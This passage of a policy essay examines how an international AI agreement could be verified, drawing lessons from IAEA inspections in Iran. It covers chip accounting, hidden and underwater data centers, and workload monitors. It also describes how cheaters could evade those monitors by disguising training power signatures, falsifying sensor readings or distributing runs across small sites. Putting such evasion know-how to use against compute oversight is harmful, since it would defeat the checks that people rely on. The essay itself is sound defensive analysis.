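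Outsiders can already learn a good deal about a large data center without going inside. The research group Epoch AI uses permits, company documents and satellite images to catalog the biggest sites, and those it has located house about 15 percent of the world's leading AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found candidate sites through public sources and earlier research, then confirmed the details. This work is encouraging for checking what a government has declared, but it is weaker evidence that hidden sites can be found, because Epoch AI looked only for sites large and visible enough to verify from public sources.

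Even a good satellite image may not reveal what a site is for, as with the unrecognized tunnel at Parchin. Inspectors eventually have to go inside. Six of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed provide for challenge inspections, which inspectors can demand on suspicion. The deadline for letting them in would matter even more than it did in Iran. A cluster of 100,000 H100s fills about 12,500 eight-chip servers, which nobody could remove unnoticed in a day. But Iran kept inspectors out of Varamin and Marivan for many months, long enough to empty a data center.

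### Underwater sites

Some researchers have worried that a government could put its chips on the seabed, where cold water would cool them. A few companies have tried this on a small scale. Microsoft ran a sealed 240-kilowatt capsule with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. Teague and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 75 to 100 capsules of about 2 megawatts each, more than anyone has demonstrated in a single underwater capsule.

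They consider power and cooling manageable. Repairs are the main obstacle, because technicians in a large cluster constantly reseat cables, clean optical connectors and replace failed parts. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A government could reduce the need for repairs by installing a lot of spare equipment, but this would take considerable money and time.

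The chance of detection depends heavily on the stage of the project. During construction, satellites can watch the shipyards that can make pressure vessels. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables such a site needs. These ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off.

Detection is much harder once the capsules are running. Satellites cannot see them at the depths in use today, and the sea usually disperses their heat before it shows at the surface. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but Teague and colleagues estimate that the microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the suspect country's waters. Ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency. Observers have another chance to detect the site when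 the vessels return for maintenance.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would more likely choose an underground site or one that looks like an ordinary factory. Such a site would be easier to find once it was running, but its construction would attract less attention. Their analysis also leaves a gap, since monitors who start work when an agreement takes effect would have missed any cable laid earlier. Inspectors had a similar problem in Iran, which had finished most of its undeclared work before they knew where to look.

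### Finding the chips

The alternative is to track the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, names computing power as one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because governments can control the movement of the hardware. Chip accounting would keep a running record of where every advanced AI chip is. Each party would declare the chips it already has, and inspectors would count them. Monitors would then follow new chips from the factory to a declared data center, and cameras or repeated counts would confirm that they stayed there.

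Inspectors could also check a chip's location without visiting it. The chip exchanges signed messages with servers in known places, and the delay in its replies sets a maximum distance between them. However, anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can forge the replies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

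Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, mainly because they doubt the search would succeed. They think a government that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, each drawing about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes use. Several such clusters might then train one model together. A rule about data centers would also cover many irrelevant buildings, since over 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI when they wrote. Some of those buildings are highly sensitive, such as those that run classified government networks. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, so monitors tracking chips would have few places to start. Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring data center construction.

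The narrow chip supply chain gives monitors an advantage they lack in the nuclear case. Iran could mill its own uranium ore at Varamin, but nobody can yet build a secret factory for leading AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines required. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect monitors to be able to track new production. If they can, they would only have to search for hidden chips made before the agreement.

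A government that wanted to cheat could leave some of those older chips out of its first declaration, which would then be incomplete, as Iran's was. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, but they would still expect roughly a million chips to be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is.

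### What smuggling shows about chip accounts

American export controls give some idea of how well governments can track chips today. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's total AI computing capacity and about 3 percent of the world's.

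Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a median of about 530,000. It then multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods rest on large guesses. For the first method, the share of smuggling that has come to light could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

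One of the leads came from simple counts. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites listed only about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI says it is possible that none did. Comparing records can thus expose a gap that satellite images would not show.

The smuggling figures are an imperfect guide to what would happen under an AI agreement. Much of the trade reported in China consisted of small orders for many buyers, and reselling the chips is legal there. Under an agreement, both the exporting and importing governments would have promised to track the chips. But a government that decided to cheat would have more resources than most smugglers.

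### How accurate would the accounts have to be?

If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3 percent of the world's stock, the stock is about 22 million:

660,000 ÷ 0.03 = 22,000,000

A hidden cluster of 100,000 is then less than half a percent of the total:

100,000 ÷ 22,000,000 ≈ 0.45%

Accounts accurate to 1 percent would leave 220,000 H100-equivalents in doubt, enough for two such clusters. Detecting even one would require accuracy better than 0.45 percent. As the stock grows, the same percentage error covers more chips. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, 1 percent would be enough for 20 clusters.

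The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed would prohibit training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would pass the lowest limit in about seven hours, a limit of 10^25 in three days, and the highest in just over nine months. These times assume that each chip achieves 40 percent of its peak speed, which is about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training, so that the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

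This makes small accounting errors more dangerous than they were in Iran. The uranium metal missing from Iran's accounts, which the IAEA at first attributed to measurement error, was far too little for a bomb. In chip accounts, a discrepancy that looked like ordinary error could include all the chips needed for a violation.

Chips should be easier to account for than uranium, however, because inspectors can count them one at a time. The errors would come mostly from false declarations, poor records and chips that an owner claimed to have scrapped. A 1 percent error is therefore an illustration, not a forecast, and inspectors could probably do much better at declared sites. But even a perfect count there would miss chips that the owner had never declared.

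### Would several layers be enough?

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that governments combine six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement.

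The technical layers still need a good deal of research, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around them until that research is done. They also work best on chips that inspectors know about, because chips in a hidden building would have no sensors attached. Detecting undeclared sites would rely heavily on informants, interviews and spies. Those methods are available now, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

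The value of combining layers depends on whether they are independent. Three layers that each miss a hidden site half the time will all miss it one time in eight if their failures are unrelated, but half the time if a single leak causes all their failures. In Iran, the IAEA probably depended on one country for most of its first leads, and Iran had obtained some of the agency's confidential documents. An AI inspectorate with several nominally independent layers could have the same weakness.

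Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) are more confident. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they propose a global chip registry, supply-chain audits and inspections, drawing partly on nuclear safeguards. They argue that credible mechanisms already exist and that together they would make violations detectable, although they concede that some of the hardware is not ready.

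Iran's case only partly supports this argument. Intelligence, satellite images and samples together exposed undeclared nuclear work there, but mostly many years late and with the help of uranium particles, which have no known counterpart in computing.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Its analysis assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both sides act competently. The group estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could then acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of some 200 million worldwide.

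The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and it remains substantially uncertain. It still expects a project of that size to progress slowly, because the declared projects would have so much more computing power. In a discussion of the plan, a critic proposed dismantling the chip industry instead. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 hidden chips might then give a real advantage, whereas they would matter little if declared computing kept growing. How well inspectors need to detect hidden sites therefore depends partly on how much computing power the agreement allows declared projects to have.

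The Iranian record best supports Koopmanschap and Barten's view that detection depends on size. Intelligence agencies and inspectors uncovered nearly all of Iran's efforts to produce nuclear material, which needed industrial plants. Most of what they missed was weapon design, workshops and storage. By this comparison, a running cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be at serious risk of discovery, while a much smaller one, or a warehouse of unused chips, could remain hidden for years.

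The same critic in the AI Futures Project discussion put the chance that spies would expose a covert project at over 70 percent, and added that its chips would probably wear out after about five years. If monitors controlled new chip production, a hidden data center would gradually lose capacity, whereas Iran could keep its equipment in containers and wait. We can't use Iran's record to check the 70 percent estimate, because that record includes only the sites that somebody found.

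## What would reveal a secret training run?

A secret training run, meaning the training of an AI model in breach of an agreement, could happen at a hidden data center or at one that inspectors visit regularly. It would leave nothing comparable to uranium dust. Some of Iran's weapons work also left no dust, because engineers modeled a nuclear device on computers without nuclear material. The IAEA had to judge that work mainly from documents.

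### Iran's computer modeling

By November 2011, member states had told the IAEA that Iran had modeled implosion devices before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. Some of this modeling had no use outside a nuclear explosive. One government later reported a 2009 project to calculate how certain materials respond to pressure and heat, according to the agency's final assessment of 2015.

The agency compared this intelligence with papers that Iranian researchers had published, and some of the text, dimensions and other parameters matched. The overlap suggests that the secret studies came from the same research. But it is weaker evidence than independent confirmation, because a forger could have copied from the papers.

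Iran said the papers on neutron calculations came from the work of a named researcher who had completed a doctorate, and in April 2015 it let the agency examine the thesis. Iran denied that anyone in the country had ever modeled a nuclear explosive device. It said that modeling high explosives had conventional military uses that were irrelevant to the agency's concerns and that it was not in a position to discuss.

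The agency concluded that Iran had modeled a nuclear device in both periods, but it called the calculations incomplete and fragmented. That description fits either a limited effort or a serious one that the agency had seen only in part. The assessment mentions no inspection of computers or their records, which might have shown which it was. The agency also accepted that some of the modeling applied to conventional explosives.

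An AI inspectorate could have the records that the IAEA lacked if the parties agreed, before any suspicion arose, to keep them. It would still have to deal with governments that refused to explain their military computing.

### How little time a run needs

Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about three days and one of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Smaller clusters take proportionally longer. From October 2023 until January 2025, American developers had to report runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

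| H100 chips | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 8 years |

Inspectors reached Varamin and Marivan 16 to 17 years after the work there ended. A large cluster could have finished several training runs in the months Iran spent refusing access. Building a hidden data center takes much longer than training one model in it, so construction gives inspectors their best chance to prevent a run. At a declared site the chips are already in place, so inspectors would have to notice a change of use within days or weeks.

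The risk of being caught after training can still deter a government that needs time to benefit from the model. Offering a model to millions of users takes many chips for as long as the service lasts, and a project that needs a series of training runs gives inspectors several chances to detect it. Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely so that inspectors can re-examine them when their methods improve, which means a cheater would also have to worry about future methods. But late discovery deters cheating only if penalties follow, and Iran's experience at Lavisan-Shian, where the agency gave up after Iran razed the site, would not discourage anyone.

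Discovering a secret training run late is of little use if the danger comes from the model itself. A government can copy a finished model to another site, and could use it in a cyberattack or lose control of it before inspectors finish their first round of questions.

### Checks at declared data centers

Scher and Thiergart propose that each data center account for its chip time. The operator lists what the chips did, inspectors check the list, and the unexplained hours must be too few for a forbidden run. At the speed used above, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so the run would use 0.8 percent and could pass for an accounting error. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use 8 percent and be much harder to hide.

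Researchers have proposed several ways to test the operator's list.

| Check | What it can prove | Access it needs | Protection of secrets | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logs | That data the operator produces later are the data that crossed the site's boundary | Devices on all external cables, and guards or cameras around the building | Inspectors receive only short codes computed from the data | A published design |
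| Re-running a sample | That the declared work produced the declared model | The model, code and data, inside a jointly guarded cluster | Little more than a pass or fail leaves the cluster | Tests on small models |
| Classifying work by power draw | That a chip is training a model, or is not | Sensors on the chips or their power cables | Inspectors see no code, data or model | Laboratory tests on one to eight chips |
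| Limiting bandwidth | That groups of chips cannot efficiently train together | Control of the network equipment | Inspectors see no code | A proposal that needs minor changes to existing equipment |

A log that the operator writes and keeps is only a claim. To make it harder to falsify, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that reads everything entering or leaving a data center and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and from which nobody can work out the data. The inspectors store the hashes. Later they pick some at random, and the operator must produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks will catch at least one false record with 96 percent probability:

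1 − 0.999^3200 ≈ 0.96

The device is meant to stop the operator from getting a calculation's results out of the building unnoticed. This also requires physically guarding the building, since someone could carry a disk through the door. The device cannot detect a calculation whose results stay inside. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

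Re-running goes further because inspectors repeat part of the training. Training changes a model in many small steps, and the developer saves snapshots of the model along the way. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer first commits to these snapshots by publishing a hash. A random number that nobody could have known beforehand then determines which few segments of the run to check. For each segment, the inspectors load the starting snapshot, repeat the steps with the recorded data, and measure how close the result is to the ending snapshot. Small differences are normal because chips do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding.

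A dishonest operator might invent snapshots that pass this test. Baker and colleagues therefore list extra tests, such as whether each snapshot fits the data it saw most recently better than older data, but warn that someone could find a way around these too. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tried occasional re-running on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters and found that it added little work for the developer. Both *Training Witnesses* and *SciCheck* aimed to catch dishonest researchers, who have far fewer resources than a government. Cryptographic proofs could offer stronger guarantees, but *OVIG* (2026) reports that they remain costly and hard to use at scale for large models.

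Even a perfect re-run cannot reveal work the operator left off the list. Inspectors can look for that work in the chips' electricity use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its power draw as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. Training stands out because the chip's power draw dips briefly when it periodically updates the model's parameters.

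*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise. Researchers have since done so. Using the chips' built-in sensors, Rahman and Tajdari identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine types of chip, but accuracy fell to 43 percent on the hardest disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp caught 48 to 88 percent of their hardest case, and at least 98 percent after adding a check for the dip in power. Their disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The built-in sensors cover more types of chip, but the operator's software reads them and could falsify the readings. An external probe avoids that problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

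*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that first records the permitted work and then flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of cheating. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training on one chip, typically within three seconds. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the first recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and never raise an alarm. Inspectors can test the monitor with training they run themselves, but this exposes only some of the failures.

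The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could respond only when thousands of chips raised alarms together, as they would in a large run, but nobody has shown this working in a full data center. Baker and colleagues also consider classification too coarse to verify most rules by itself, because it can show that a chip is training something but not whether the agreement allows it.

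Limits on bandwidth would make some forbidden runs impractical. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are short. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and slow ones between groups. A site with these connections could serve users but could not efficiently combine its chips for one large run. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this limit.

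### Secrecy as an obstacle

Iran's refusal to discuss conventional explosives shows how military secrecy can stop an inquiry. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. The problem is worse for AI in one respect, because a stolen copy of a model works as well as the original, while an inspector who learns that a state has enriched uranium cannot carry it away.

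The usual proposal is a computing cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and protect the chips, so they can trust the results, while the inspected state controls everything that leaves the room. Such a cluster would need hardware that rival governments both trust, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data center computing, but could after about five years of serious effort.

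Koopmanschap and Barten propose a cruder interim solution, in which the operator switches off any chips whose use inspectors cannot establish, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. This needs little new technology, but a government would have to give up computing power it may regard as vital to its defense.

### Training spread over many sites

A government could avoid these checks by dividing a run among many small, undeclared sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an agreement to halt risky AI development, under which any cluster larger than 16 H100s would have to be registered. One cluster of 16 would need about five years to perform even 10^24 FLOP, but thousands of such clusters working together could do it much faster.

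MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that MIRI's original definition left this route open. MIRI simulated such runs and then added a limit on the total memory of an unregistered cluster. It says the limit nearly doubles a cheater's costs and requires five times as many sites. These figures are uncertain because the simulation extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried.

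Sensors in declared data centers would not detect such a network, and each site would use too little power to attract attention. Inspectors who found a site could mistake it for a small, legal cluster. But spreading 100,000 chips across more than 6,000 rooms would leave just as many missing from the chip accounts and require more people to install and repair them. MIRI expects a network to need tens of thousands of sites and considers it impossible to guarantee that no technician would report it. Chip records and human sources are therefore more useful than any sensor for finding such a network.

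### What people can reveal

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might reveal a secret training run. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. A secret run at a declared site would involve researchers, officials, data center staff and the people who defeated the sensors. A hidden site would also involve builders, suppliers and accountants.

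But a government can choose a small, loyal group and watch it closely. The contributor counts also come from projects that did not try to limit who knew about them. As AI systems take over more engineering, a project will need fewer people.

Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between inspectors and employees, to make reporting possible under a repressive government. Employees could also see the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work, so they would recognize a false statement. Interviews can expose contradictions even when nobody intends to confess. To protect trade secrets, the parties could limit questions to agreed subjects.

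National intelligence agencies can watch a state without its permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to expose each other's cheating, because each would have an interest in doing so. But a rival also has an interest in exaggerating. It could invent evidence, or share genuine documents while withholding the ones that explain them. Iran accuses Israel of inventing evidence, and outsiders who saw only a selection of the archive Israel seized could not rule out that it had withheld documents that explained the others.

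### Checking a tip

The IAEA considered its 2011 information credible because it came from a variety of sources and agreed on technical details, names and dates. Such agreement counts for less if several governments got their information from the same place. Checking a detail on the ground gives stronger evidence. The agency had documents describing three workshops that had allegedly made parts for fitting a warhead to a missile. In October 2015 inspectors visited the two that still operated, and both matched the documents. This made it less likely that someone had invented the documents, though it did not prove what the workshops had made. Checking can also weaken a case, as when the agency decided that one of its indicators of work on neutron sources was less convincing than it had thought.

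Suppose an informant says that a declared data center trained a forbidden model in March. Inspectors could compare the claim with power readings and chip-hours for that month, re-run some of the work the operator declared, and interview staff separately. If the informant supplies a file, inspectors could check it against the hashes stored at the time for files crossing the site's boundary. A match would show that nobody had forged the file afterwards, but finding no match would prove little, because the file might never have crossed the boundary.

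For a hidden site, inspectors would have no such records. They would need to look for missing chips, unexplained electricity use and suspicious buildings, and then ask for access. They should also give the accused state enough evidence to respond. Iran complained that the IAEA withheld a comparison of uranium particles. But sharing evidence may expose an informant, so inspectors should find a second source before confronting the state.

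### When officials explain evidence away

Sound evidence is useless if the people who receive it dismiss it. Someone has to decide whether missing chip-hours are a clerical error or part of a secret run, and that person may prefer to call them an error to avoid a diplomatic crisis or save the agreement. Sensors that often raise false alarms would make it easier to justify ignoring a real one.

Iran's missing uranium metal shows how hard it can be to tell bias from caution. The IAEA's 2014 decision to attribute the discrepancy to measurement uncertainty may have been reasonable given the measurements available. But a year later, the governments that wanted the nuclear deal to begin had little reason to question it.

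Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous findings in steps, from requesting clarification to inspecting more closely to temporarily shutting down the cluster. This would let officials act without first accusing a government of cheating. The parties could also agree in advance that an unexplained gap of a certain size automatically triggers an inspection. Officials would then find it harder to ignore such a gap, but they would have to accept some inspections over honest mistakes, and governments that feared inspection would push for a larger gap to be allowed.
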